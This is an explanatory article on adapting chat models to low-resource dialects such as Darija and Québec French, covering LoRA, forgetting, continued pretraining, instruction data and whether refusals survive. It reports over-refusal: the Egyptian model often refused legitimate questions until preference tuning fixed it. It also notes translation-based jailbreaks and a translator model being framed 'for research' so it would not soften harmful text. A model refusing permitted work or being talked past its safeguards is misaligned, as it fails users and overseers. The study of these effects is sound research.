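# Adapting large language models to low-resource dialects, and whether safety tuning survives

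## What does adapting a chat model to a dialect involve?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chat models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemma are then trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Most of the text used in both stages of training is in English and a few dozen other standard languages. People who write to a chat model in Moroccan Arabic, Québec French or Singlish tend to get worse answers than people who write in standard Arabic, French or English.

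Dialect adaptation means training an existing model further on dialect text to close that gap. Building a new model from scratch would take far more dialect text than anyone has. The further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that all its abilities depend on, including its ability to refuse harmful requests. So a model can get much better at a dialect while getting worse at refusing. It can also keep refusing as before, or it may never have refused harmful requests in that dialect.

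### Dialect and standard variety

A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language that differs from a related standard variety, the codified form used in schools, government and most printed text. People often speak a dialect far more than they write it.

Darija, the Arabic of Morocco, is one example of a low-resource dialect. *Atlas-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first chat models for Darija, puts its speakers at 40 million and describes it as a blend of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), Amazigh (Berber), French and Spanish. Morocco conducts official business in MSA. In the 2024 census by the HCP, Morocco's planning office, Darija is the most widely used variety, at 91.9% of the population, but it has no separate entry among the languages people read and write, which include Arabic (99.2% of literate people aged ten and over), French and English.

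The limited written Darija that exists comes largely from phones and social networks, in two alphabets and with no fixed spelling. "How are you?" can be "kidayr?" in Latin letters or كيداير in Arabic ones, and the Arabic form has more than one spelling. This also makes progress harder to measure. Shang and colleagues point out that a score based on word overlap between a model's output and a reference text will penalize good Darija that is spelled differently from the reference.

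*DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats dialects as points on a continuum around a related language that has plenty of text, with mostly regular differences in sounds, word endings and vocabulary. Italian *albero*, "tree", is *àrvulu* in Sicilian. The paper places Saudi Arabic close to Standard Arabic and Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, far from it. Small grammatical words, such as pronouns and prepositions, change faster than the rest, and replacing a dialect's small words with standard ones before translation into English helped the models more than replacing its other words did. A model trained on the standard can therefore handle much of a dialect but has trouble with some of its most common words. Its writing also tends to revert to the standard. When Shang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to translate into Darija, the models often produced Standard Arabic or a mixture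 of the two.

Dialect text is severely scarce. DarijaBERT, an earlier and much smaller Darija model that can analyse text but cannot chat, was trained on about 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Jais, an Arabic model built mainly around MSA, had 116 billion Arabic tokens, and the largest models train on more than ten trillion tokens of all kinds. Egyptian Arabic has over 100 million native speakers, but Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Nile-Chat*, managed to assemble only 1.15 billion words. They had to transcribe audio and video to get 829 million of those words because too little written text existed.

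### The training stages, and where refusals come from

In pretraining, the developer trains the network on unlabelled text, adjusting its weights at every position to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which will plausibly continue any text, including the start of directions for something dangerous. It may occasionally produce a refusal because the web contains refusals, but nobody has specifically trained it to refuse.

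Instruction tuning, which papers usually abbreviate as SFT (supervised fine-tuning), trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good answer. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it is commonly scored only on the tokens of the answer, given the prompt, as in both of the Arabic projects above. If some pairs consist of a harmful request and a polite refusal, the model learns to produce the refusal.

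Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which answers to the same prompt are better or worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A refusal is the better answer to a request for a bomb recipe but the worse answer to a request for a soup recipe.

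Safety tuning, then, is a share of the data in the stages after pretraining, not really a stage of its own. Shang and colleagues put safety examples into the Egyptian instruction data and then used half of them again for preference tuning. Outsiders rarely know in such detail how the big companies train their chat models, but the refusals presumably come from the same two stages. The safety examples are mostly in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, notes that researchers designed most safety methods for English, and that these methods rely on large annotated datasets that most of the world's languages lack. A model that learned to refuse a request from English examples may or may not recognise the same request in Darija.

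### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on new data can undo its earlier training. In the severe form, called catastrophic forgetting, the model becomes much worse at things it could do before. This happens because the training objective measures performance only on the new data, so training makes weight changes that improve that performance even if they damage other abilities.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting in Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion weights. They trained it further on code or mathematics and tracked its average score on three English tests of common sense and school science. With full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, the model scored 0.613 after further pretraining on mathematical web pages, 0.545 after further pretraining on code, and 0.414 after instruction tuning on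 programming problems. The mathematical pages, which contain a great deal of ordinary English, caused the least forgetting. Perhaps, then, adapting a model to a dialect close to what it already knows would cause less forgetting than adapting it to a distant one. But code and mathematics aren't dialects, so this is weak evidence.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives a more specific account of forgetting. Han, Song and Park froze different parts of several models during training and traced forgetting to the output embeddings (the rows of numbers from which a model computes each token's probability) of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. A small change to the training algorithm removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in all seven set-ups that trained stably. This might matter for refusals learned in English, because a Darija corpus in Arabic script contains few English tokens.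 But that is a guess, and the result concerns forgetting in general.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. *MSSR* (2026), a paper on how to schedule replay, calls it a particularly practical choice because it works on the data and combines easily with fine-tuning methods that need little compute. But Han and colleagues observe that the original data are often unavailable. A university team that adapts a company's chat model to a dialect and wants to replay safety examples will usually have to find substitutes.

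### LoRA

Dialect projects often leave most of the original weights alone. The method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for exactly this kind of cheap specialisation. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. LoRA replaces each matrix W that it adapts by

W + (α/r) BA

W is a d × k matrix that stays frozen. Training changes only B, which is d × r, and A, which is r × k. The developer chooses the rank r, which is much smaller than d and k, and the constant α scales BA's contribution. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the starting model until training changes it.

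For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16,777,216 numbers, LoRA at rank 16 trains 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers in B and A, or about 0.8% as many. At rank 256, it trains 2,097,152, or 12.5%. On GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues tried, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. These savings are a large part of why small groups can adapt models at all. In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) adapted three models to Québec French by updating around 1% of the parameters. They report better scores on the dialect with very little loss on standard French.

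Adaptation can weaken a model's refusals even when its original weights are frozen. For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx plus (α/r)BAx, where W is the frozen weights and the second term is learned during dialect training. The second term can cancel part of the first. Subtracting it restores the original model, including its refusals, but also removes the dialect training.

LoRA seems to reduce forgetting, but the model also learns less. In the code experiment of Biderman and colleagues, LoRA at rank 256 ended with a score of 0.617 on the English tests, compared with 0.545 for full fine-tuning. However, it solved only 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning led to catastrophic forgetting in Darija and that LoRA worked better, and they cite the Llama experiments in support.

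The Darija models use rank 256, and at that rank the mathematics runs of Biderman and colleagues showed LoRA forgetting nearly as much as full fine-tuning (0.616 against 0.613 in further pretraining, 0.567 against 0.559 in instruction tuning). The match isn't exact, since the Darija models multiply BA by 0.5 and the Llama models multiplied it by 2. Still, a high rank reduces some of the protection against forgetting that people associate with LoRA. Large learning rates, meaning large steps at each update, do too. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested RoBERTa, a small older language model, and found that LoRA with large learning rates forgot more than full fine-tuning did. None of these experiments measured refusals. They scored common sense, school science and general language modelling, so applying their results to refusals assumes that refusals fade at the same pace.

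### Three routes to a dialect chat model

The shortest route is to tune a finished chat model directly on dialect instructions. The Darija project did this with the chat versions of Gemma 2, and skipped further pretraining because there wasn't enough Darija text for it. The starting model's refusals are intact when tuning begins, and the adapted model could inherit all of them. It could also lose them, since every training step moves the model away from the version the developer tested. Some teams also run further pretraining on a chat model, which poses a similar risk to its refusals.

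A longer approach is to start from the base model, continue pretraining on dialect text, and then rebuild the chat behaviour with the team's own instruction and preference data. The Egyptian project did this with the base version of Gemma 3. A model built this way inherits no trained refusals, because Google's safety tuning went into the chat version. The base model may contribute a general knowledge of what people consider dangerous or illegal, which presumably makes refusals easier to teach, but the team still has to teach them. A team that leaves out safety examples should expect a fluent model with few dependable refusals.

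The remaining route also continues pretraining on a base model, but then adds the chat behaviour by weight arithmetic. The team subtracts the weights of the developer's base model from those of the developer's chat model, then adds the difference (the chat vector) to its own dialect-trained model. This requires no safety data and no chat data in the dialect. The chat vector includes the changes from the developer's safety tuning, so the new model could also gain the chat model's refusals, provided that the vector still works on weights that dialect training has changed.

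*BYOL* (2026) adapts models to low-resource languages. Merging helped the adapted models keep the original models' English-centred behaviour on bias and toxicity, but the paper says merging alone is unlikely to guarantee robust safety across languages. The project studied separate languages rather than dialects, and bias and toxicity are not quite the same as refusing harmful requests.

### Four outcomes

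Two rates describe most of the possible outcomes. The violation rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model wrongly declines.

| Outcome | Starting model, in the dialect | Adapted model, in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones | Does the same |
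| Eroded | Refuses harmful requests | Answers more of them |
| Altered | Refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones | Refuses in a different pattern, for instance harmless requests too |
| Never present | Answers harmful requests | Still answers them |

Altered behaviour is easy to miss, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. Shang and colleagues report that the Egyptian model frequently refused legitimate questions when people tried it after instruction tuning, and that they used preference tuning to correct this. Those refusals were new rather than altered behaviour, since the project began from a base model. But a chat model could also learn to refuse legitimate questions from dialect data with too many refusals, and only the false refusal rate would show it.

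Somebody who tests only the adapted model may not be able to tell the "eroded" row from the "never present" row, because in both cases the model answers harmful requests in the dialect. Erosion is the loss, through further training, of safety behaviour that the starting model had. Non-transfer is the failure of safety behaviour learned in one variety to appear in another, and it can happen without any adaptation. For example, *BYOL* mentions translation-based jailbreaks, in which somebody gets past a model's refusals by putting the request into another language. Gentler training might prevent erosion, but it can't fix non-transfer, because the starting model has no refusals in the dialect to preserve.

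To distinguish refusals lost during adaptation from refusals the model never had, researchers need to give the same harmful prompts to the starting model and the adapted model, in both the dialect and the standard variety or English. Adaptation can erode a model's English refusals even if the model never refused such prompts in Darija.

Even then, a rising violation rate can mislead. Suppose the starting model barely understands Darija and answers a harmful request with harmless nonsense, which does not count as a violation. Once adaptation teaches it the dialect, it gives a coherent and harmful answer, so the violation rate rises even though the model refuses no less often than before. Counting refusals separately from useless answers avoids this problem. Models rebuilt from a base model have no earlier chat model to compare with. The closest substitute is the chat version that the original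 developer made from the same base, but a gap between the two reflects differences in the two teams' safety data more than any damage from the dialect training.

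## When does further pretraining on dialect text help?

Two of the three routes to a dialect chat model include continued pretraining on unlabelled dialect text. It is the natural choice when a team has only forum posts and old novels, because it needs no written questions and answers. But it often does little. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models further on the same amount of Québec French. With the better of two kinds of text, the score for knowledge of regional expressions rose by 8.2 points in one model and by 1.5 points or less in six, and fell in the two that had started strongest.

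### From raw text to an adapted model

For the first Québec study, Khan, Saidani and colleagues collected 86.57 million tokens from nine sources. About 60% is formal text from public-domain books from 1800 to 1960, Wikipedia articles on Québec, and the newspaper *Le Soleil*. The rest is from forums, comment sections and a small set of transcribed interviews, and two thirds of this portion comes from a single forum. The team removed web markup and extra spaces but kept the odd spelling, because the model is supposed to learn it. The corpus is much smaller than those of similar projects, which by the team's count used 340 million tokens for Galician and 4.2 billion for Basque.

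Choosing text by source is simple but crude. For example, whatever people post on a Montréal car forum counts as Québec French. Text from the open web needs sorting, usually by a small classifier that estimates which dialect a sentence belongs to. *Computational Linguistics Meets Libyan Dialect* (2025) compares several such classifiers on 540,000 sentences in 18 Arabic dialects. These classifiers use n-grams, short runs of adjacent words or letters, some of which are much more common in one dialect than in the others. The labels themselves can be doubtful. In *DialectLLM* (2026), a model trained to identify varieties of English often labelled conversations containing "wee" as Scottish when the corpus labelled them Irish, though both labels are reasonable.

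General-purpose filters can do more harm than doubtful dialect labels. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16 filters for web text, several of which keep text resembling Wikipedia or another source that someone considers high quality. Such a filter would probably discard much of a dialect forum before anyone checked which dialect it was in.

Training then runs over the text in chunks, of 1,024 tokens in both Québec studies. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

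L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 1% adds 4.61. After each batch of chunks, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Both Québec teams did this with LoRA.

Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, so a team has to raise it again for the model to learn much from new text, but this also makes the model forget some of what it learned before. Both Québec teams raised the rate to 0.00001 over the first tenth of training and then lowered it gradually. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), raising the rate again and replaying a little of the old text gave a good balance between learning and forgetting. Without replay, the loss on the original English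 text rose by 0.27 when the new text was also English, and by 1.39 when it was German. The increase for a dialect is presumably between these two, and smaller for Québec French than for Darija.

For a dialect project, replay mostly means mixing standard-language text into the training data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. For the largest model, with six billion weights, the final loss averaged over the three languages was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. At least for separate languages, then, the first 25% of replay gave most of the benefit.

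Finally, researchers must choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to keep. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim held back 5% of each source from training and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on that text. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, instead stopped every run at 2,500 steps to avoid choosing checkpoints with the same tests they report. Choosing by loss makes sense if a lower loss means a better grasp of the dialect, but in Québec French the two were only loosely related.

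### The first Québec study

Khan, Saidani and colleagues adapted three models: CroissantLLMChat, a small French-English chat model, and two of Meta's Llama models, with one and eight billion weights. They trained each model for up to six passes over the corpus, without replay. After six passes, the models' average scores on four tests of Québec French had risen by 4.45, 1.18 and 1.72 points, respectively. On four tests of standard French, the average score also rose for CroissantLLMChat and the larger Llama but fell by 8.03 points for the smaller Llama, so the team's overall conclusion that little standard French was lost doesn't hold for every model.

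The gains are weaker evidence than they look. On one of the tests, QFrBLiMP, the larger Llama was almost certainly giving the same answer every time. The test shows the model two sentences and asks which is correct, and the model scored 32.44 before adaptation, after three passes and after six. The score is a macro-F1, which is the average of a measure of accuracy (F1) for each possible answer. If a model always gives the answer that is right in 48% of cases, its F1 is about 0.649 for that answer and zero for the other, which averages to 32.44 out of 100.

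The test of regional expressions has a similar problem. It offers ten definitions for each expression, and the larger Llama rose from 5.84 to 8.91, still below the 10% or so expected from random guessing. The model's biggest gain, from 34.37 to 57.11 on the sentiment of film reviews, also started at almost exactly the score it would get by always giving the same answer (34.2). The model may have learned some French from the corpus, or it may only have stopped giving the same answer every time.

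### Nine models, 30 million tokens each

The second study has better controls. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim adapted CroissantLLM, three Llama models and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Every run used LoRA at rank 32 and, with one exception, exactly 30 million tokens from the same Québec corpus. They repeated each run three times with different random seeds. They computed the probability the model assigned to each candidate answer, adjusted for length, and took the most probable, rather than asking the model to write an answer. Under this scoring, CroissantLLM starts at 27.5 on the expression test, well above guessing, but the numbers aren't comparable with the first study's.

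The expression test, QFrCoRE, has 4,633 Québec expressions taken from online collections of regional language. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) introduced the test and gives the example "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" (literally "fasten your toque with wire"), which means "brace yourself". A companion test, MFrCoE, has 4,938 expressions from the French of France. Comparing scores on the two tests helps show whether a model has learned Québec expressions or has just become better at matching expressions to definitions.

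The team varied the training text in smaller steps on CroissantLLM than on the other models. The table lists the model's score and the amount of literary text for each mixture.

| Training text | Literary text (million tokens) | Québec expressions | Reading comprehension | Perplexity, Québec French | Perplexity, standard French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.5 | 56.2 | 17.24 | 8.31 |
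| Formal only | 8.8 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 15.63 | 9.89 |
| 75% formal | 6.6 | 33.9 | 40.2 | 15.79 | 9.73 |
| 50% formal | 4.4 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 15.99 | 9.62 |
| 25% formal | 2.2 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 16.30 | 9.53 |
| Informal only | 0 | 28.2 | 38.9 | 23.19 | 10.70 |
| 50% formal, 60M tokens | about 8.8 | 33.8 | 43.5 | 15.67 | 9.84 |
| Whole corpus minus literature | 0 | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.46 | 11.73 |

The gain came mostly from literary text, not from formality in general. Formal text raised the expression score from 27.5 to 35.7, and every step towards informal text lowered it. But when the team replaced the old books in the full corpus with more of everything else, the score dropped from 33.7 to 28.3, which removed most of the gain. Leaving out Wikipedia, a formal source twice the size, barely changed the score (33.8). The two mixtures with no literary text scored within 0.1 of each other, and as little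 as 2.2 million tokens of literature produced more than half of the best gain.

Doubling the mixture to 60 million tokens, half formal and half informal, didn't help either. It scored 33.8, 0.1 above the 30-million-token version. If the team sampled it in the same proportions, the larger mixture contained about as much literature as the formal-only corpus but scored 1.9 points lower. The forum posts seem to have diluted the literature or counteracted its benefit.

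It is hard to say how far this result generalizes. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim suggest that books from before 1960 contain the traditional expressions that the test covers, while news, encyclopedias and forums rarely do, but they didn't check the texts for those expressions. On a test of current Montréal slang, forum text might well have helped most. For a dialect with little literature, such as Darija, it is probably best to look for text that contains what the model's users will need it to understand.

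### The fall in reading comprehension

CroissantLLM learned expressions from the formal corpus, but its score on Fr-BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about passages in standard French, fell from 56.2 to 37.7. All three models in the first study also lost points on this test, and Khan, Saidani and colleagues blame the lack of question-and-answer text in their corpus.

CroissantLLM scored barely better than guessing before adaptation, so its fall from 56.2 to 37.7 is weak evidence of how well a model that could read beforehand would read afterwards. The test has only 178 questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them. Random guessing would score about 50, and always giving the same answer would score 33.3. The fall therefore suggests that adaptation left the model giving mostly one answer, which is a real and harmful change in behaviour. The rise in perplexity on standard French, from 8.31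 to 9.89, is better evidence that the model forgot something.

Replay reversed much of this. The team replaced part of the half-formal mixture with general French text, keeping the total at 30 million tokens. With 50% replay, the Fr-BoolQ score rose from 40.8 to 50.1 and standard French perplexity fell from 9.62 to 8.47, close to where it started. The expression score stayed at about 33.7, even though the model trained on half as much Québec French. Replaying a mixture of French and English worked equally well at the one share they tried. However, the sentiment score for film reviews fell from 50.8 to 43.1, which roughly cancelled the Fr-BoolQ gain, so the average over the four standard French tests hardly changed.

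### Why informal text made most models worse

Training on informal text alone lowered the Québec expression score in eight of the nine models. The average change was −4.0 points, and the worst was −7.8, in the largest Qwen model. Only CroissantLLM improved, by 0.7 points. All nine models improved on the expressions of France, by 5.0 points on average, so a team that tested only on standard French would have wrongly concluded that the adaptation had worked.

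Khan, Khoury and Kosseim attribute the loss to the scarcity of distinctive regional vocabulary in the informal text. That explains why further pretraining didn't help, but not really why it hurt. The most likely cause is ordinary forgetting, since old sayings rarely come up in forum posts and comments.

A less interesting explanation is also possible, because the score depends on how probable the model finds the wording of each definition, and training on forum posts changes the model's expectations about wording in general. The paper argues that the models can't merely have adjusted to the test format, since the two expression tests share a format and their scores moved in opposite directions. This rules out a general improvement at multiple choice, but not a new preference for some ways of phrasing a definition, which could help on one test and hurt on the other.

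### Strong models gained little

Further pretraining on formal text worked well for CroissantLLM, which had the lowest starting score of the nine models on Québec expressions. The other eight gained less than 0.4 points on average. The two with the highest starting scores got worse, with Llama-3.1 8B falling from 35.9 to 34.5 and Qwen2.5 14B from 39.1 to 36.9. The original Qwen2.5 14B still scored higher than any adapted model.

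The paper concludes that the benefit depends strongly on what the starting model already knows. That seems right for the extremes, but there isn't much of a pattern in between. Qwen2.5 0.5B started at 30.2 and Qwen2.5 7B at 33.7, and both gained 1.5 points. Unlike the rest, CroissantLLM is a French-English specialist, so its large gain may be partly due to its earlier training as well as its low starting score.

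The first study, by contrast, found the clearest benefits in the 8B Llama and concluded that a model must be large enough to absorb the new text. Its scores are doubtful, and it also trained that model on many more tokens. Six passes over 86.57 million tokens come to about 519 million, or 17 times the second study's budget. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim warn that their LoRA settings make small updates and may underestimate what larger models could gain, so strong models may need more text or bigger updates to benefit. At 30 million tokens, though, a team with access to a good 8B or 14B model would have done better not to pretrain it further, at least by this test.

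### Why a lower perplexity can mislead

Perplexity is the loss in a more readable form, exp(L). A perplexity of 17 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is popular because most dialects have no test questions, and perplexity doesn't require any.

CroissantLLM reached its lowest perplexity on Québec French, 10.46, after training on the corpus without literature, but that version had also lost most of its new expressions. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim attribute the low perplexity to easier held-out text. If they are right, 10.46 can't be compared with the 15.91 for the full corpus, because the two scores come from different texts. This would also explain why training on informal text seemed to make the model worse at predicting Québec French (23.19, against 17.24 at the start), since forum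 posts are hard to predict. Other teams could easily make the same mistake of comparing such scores, because when a team tests on a held-out part of its own corpus, any change to the corpus also changes the test text.

Perplexity can also mislead when the text stays the same. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compares training on a new language with and without some English in the mix. Perplexity fell almost identically either way, but task performance jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 with English and never rose substantially without it. The proposed explanation is that a sudden change of language early in training destroys the model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, with little effect on next-word loss. *BLOOM+1* (2022) gave an earlier hint of this mismatch. Further pretraining on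 Russian produced lower perplexity than training small add-on modules, but worse results on two tests in the larger models.

A simple reason for the mismatch is that perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens in a Québec text are ordinary French. A model can lower the average by predicting those tokens better without learning that the idiom about fastening one's toque with wire means to brace oneself. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a paper on choosing which old examples to replay, accordingly measures retained abilities separately from retained loss.

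### Making dialect-like text from the standard language

Many dialects lack even 30 million tokens, but researchers can distort standard text until it resembles a dialect. In DialUp, Bafna and colleagues create artificial dialects of a well-resourced language. For each dialect, a program replaces some sounds with similar ones, then some word endings and small grammatical words, and applies each replacement consistently. In one setting, the chance of a change is 5% for a sound, 30% for an ending and 50% for a grammatical word. Italian "accetta con riluttanza" ("accepts reluctantly") becomes "acceddu gen riluttanza", which looks somewhat like Sicilian but isn't.

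They then trained two multilingual models to translate the distorted text into English. Because this training uses translation pairs, it isn't strictly continued pretraining. For Romance varieties that one of the models, M2M, translated badly, the average BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with a reference translation) rose from 9.6 to 21.1. For Arabic dialects it rose only from 20.2 to 21.2. Bafna and colleagues think that Arabic spelling hides many of the differences in sound, so written dialects differ mostly in vocabulary and grammar, which sound changes don't imitate. Their Arabic test sentences were also very close to standard Arabic. As with Québec French, the gains tended to be largest where the starting scores were lowest.

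Srivastava and Chiang tested the idea by continuing to pretrain Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, either plain or altered in one of four ways, including DialUp's sound changes and random one-letter typos. They then froze the model, trained simple classifiers on its internal representations using labelled examples only from the standard variety, and tested the classifiers on dialects. In one example, the original model mistook a South Tyrolean request to set an alarm for a request to book a restaurant, while the model trained on typos identified it correctly.

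The typos worked better than DialUp's sound changes in eight of nine comparisons. On recognising requests in German dialects, accuracy was 61.1% for the original model, 65.4% after further pretraining on plain standard German, 67.4% with sound changes and 71.2% with typos. Bafna and colleagues, by contrast, found that random noise hardly helped, but their noise also swapped whole words for unrelated ones, which may have destroyed too much of the meaning.

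Training on misspelled text seems to help because of how models cut words into tokens. An unfamiliar spelling breaks a familiar word into odd fragments, and practice on misspelled words teaches the model to treat those fragments like the original word. With typos, gains in dialect performance correlated strongly (0.81) with how similarly the model came to represent a standard sentence and its dialect version, but practically not at all (0.01) with better prediction of text, so perplexity would have been a poor guide here too. The Arabic results fit this explanation, since Llama-2 already cuts standard Arabic almost into single letters and dialect spellings hardly make that worse. On the three Arabic tests, typos changed the score by +0.8, +0.2 and −1.3 points compared with plain standard Arabic. For an Arabic dialect, this method offers little beyond what ordinary standard Arabic text would.

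### Understanding a dialect and writing it

Both Québec studies measured understanding but did not test whether an adapted model writes more like a Quebecer. Evidence from English suggests that it may not. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 20 million tokens covering 18 varieties of English, including those of Nigeria and Hong Kong. The models' output still had almost no dialect features until the team fine-tuned them on example answers in a particular dialect. The corpus is mostly formal and has little text for each variety, so a large, informal corpus of one dialect could have more effect.

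The training also lowered scores on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, from 70.0 to 55.9 in Qwen3-8B and from 48.7 to 41.0 in Gemma-3-4B-IT, though the score barely changed in Llama-3.1-8B. Painter and colleagues updated all the weights rather than using LoRA, which may have made the losses worse. In Alali and Issam's *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, which aimed to get a model to write Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic, training on dialect text was also only one part of the method. The reported improvements in dialect writing come from merging separately trained LoRA modules and from generating several candidate answers and selecting among them in a way that takes the dialect into account.

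Neither Québec study tests safety. The benchmarks cover grammar, expressions, paraphrase, sentiment and reading, and none contains a harmful request that a model should refuse. The omission matters more in the first study because CroissantLLMChat was already a chat model, and six passes over Québec text without replay could have weakened any refusals it had. Painter and colleagues also started from a chat model, the chat version of Gemma, and their benchmarks don't cover refusals either. Both teams have released their adapted models, so refusals can still be compared before and after the dialect training.

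## How are chat models taught to follow instructions in a dialect?

Further pretraining can help a model understand a dialect, but a chat model also has to answer in it. Teams teach this through instruction tuning, which trains the model on pairs of requests and answers. Dialects have far fewer suitable pairs than English, which has millions, so teams spend most of their effort making them. Shang and colleagues assembled 458,000 pairs for Atlas-Chat, their Darija model, and later 1.85 million for Nile-Chat, their Egyptian one. How a team makes these pairs also affects whether the model learns to refuse harmful requests.

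### Where the examples come from

The easiest source of training examples is data that other researchers built for narrower purposes. A template turns each item into a request. For example, a tweet labelled "negative" becomes a request in Darija to name the tweet's sentiment, with "negative" as the answer. Existing datasets gave Atlas-Chat about 206,000 examples, or 45% of its total. They cover translation, conversion between Arabic and Latin letters, sentiment, and summarization, with news headlines as the summaries. Native speakers accepted text that mixed Darija with Standard Arabic but rejected text that mixed it with other dialects. Much of the language is authentic, but a model trained only on these examples would converse poorly, even if it labelled tweets well.

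A larger model can write training examples that are closer to what people ask a chatbot. The Atlas-Chat team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, 8,730 pages of Moroccan Wikipedia and had it write questions and answers about them. Claude also continued, answered, summarized, rephrased or explained real tweets. These examples, together with some replies to offensive comments, numbered about 42,000. Another 49,000 came from 4,392 Darija stories, which the team cut into pieces of about 2,048 tokens, using the beginning of each piece as the request and the rest as the answer. Training on these pieces is next-word prediction on ordinary text, so it partly makes up for the further pretraining that the project skipped.

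The other 161,000 or so are translations from TÜLU, a large collection of English instructions that includes conversations with ChatGPT. The team compared five translation models. The open-source ones drifted towards Standard Arabic, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Translation is the cheapest way to cover many topics, but it produces English conversations in Darija words. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude learned mainly from English, reflects Western values and may miss some nuances of Darija.

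### What translation and filtering change

Only about half of TÜLU's roughly 330,000 examples ended up in the Darija data. The team removed questions about scientific papers, since Moroccans would more likely ask those in English. They also removed every example containing the word "translate" or "translation", and everything that a language classifier did not label as English with at least 80% confidence. After translation, they removed whatever the classifier did not label as Arabic with the same confidence. This last filter may have removed some excellent Darija, because the translation instructions told Claude to use a French word where Moroccans would, and the classifier might not label an answer with a lot of French in Latin letters as Arabic.

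Instructions to the translator can also make the text closer to the standard language. In *GemMaroc*, Skiredj, Azhari and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate English instructions into Darija, and told it to prefer Standard Arabic forms when uncertain. This probably avoids some invented words, but it also puts Standard Arabic into the training answers where Darija is hardest to translate into.

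Refusals are especially easy to damage. The Atlas-Chat instructions told Claude to replace anything culturally unacceptable to Moroccans with something more acceptable. Suppose an English example pairs an obscene request with a refusal. If Claude replaces only the request, the model learns to refuse a harmless request. If Claude replaces both, the example no longer teaches refusal. Shang and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

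The translator may also refuse to translate. For Nile-Chat, Shang and colleagues told Claude that the harmful text was for research and that it must not omit or soften it. They then checked for outputs in which Claude had responded to the text instead of translating it, and for translations much longer or shorter than the original. These checks are sensible but imperfect, because a correct translation of "I can't help with that" looks just like a translator's refusal. A strict filter could delete real refusals from the training answers. It could also delete the worst requests, if Claude declined to translate them, leaving a milder set of safety examples than the English original.

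### Atlas-Chat

Atlas-Chat starts from the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. After tuning, these scored significantly higher than the base version of Gemma 2 and two Arabic models, Jais and AceGPT. The team trained with LoRA for three passes over the data. They rejected full fine-tuning but give no scores for it, so it's hard to know how bad the forgetting was or how much of it LoRA prevented.

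The finished models understand English but are designed to reply only in Darija. When asked in English why Morocco's football team is called the Atlas Lions, for example, the 9B model answers in Darija. If the models still refuse the requests Gemma refused, they presumably do so in Darija too, although Gemma learned to refuse mostly in other languages.

The training data contain very little that could teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The team took 3,219 YouTube comments that annotators had labelled offensive and had Claude write a safe response to each. These examples make up at most 0.7% of the training set. The template pairs each comment with an instruction to reply politely, so the model learns to stay polite to a rude person when told to, rather than to refuse a request for help with a crime. The translated conversations may contain some ordinary refusals, but the team doesn't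 count them.

The Atlas-Chat evaluation covers knowledge, reading, common sense, sentiment, translation, summarization and general instructions. It doesn't include harmful requests for either the adapted models or the original Gemma models. This is a missed opportunity, because Atlas-Chat is one of the few dialect projects that started from a finished chat model, and a before-and-after test would have been easy to run.

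### How much of Atlas-Chat's gain is answer format?

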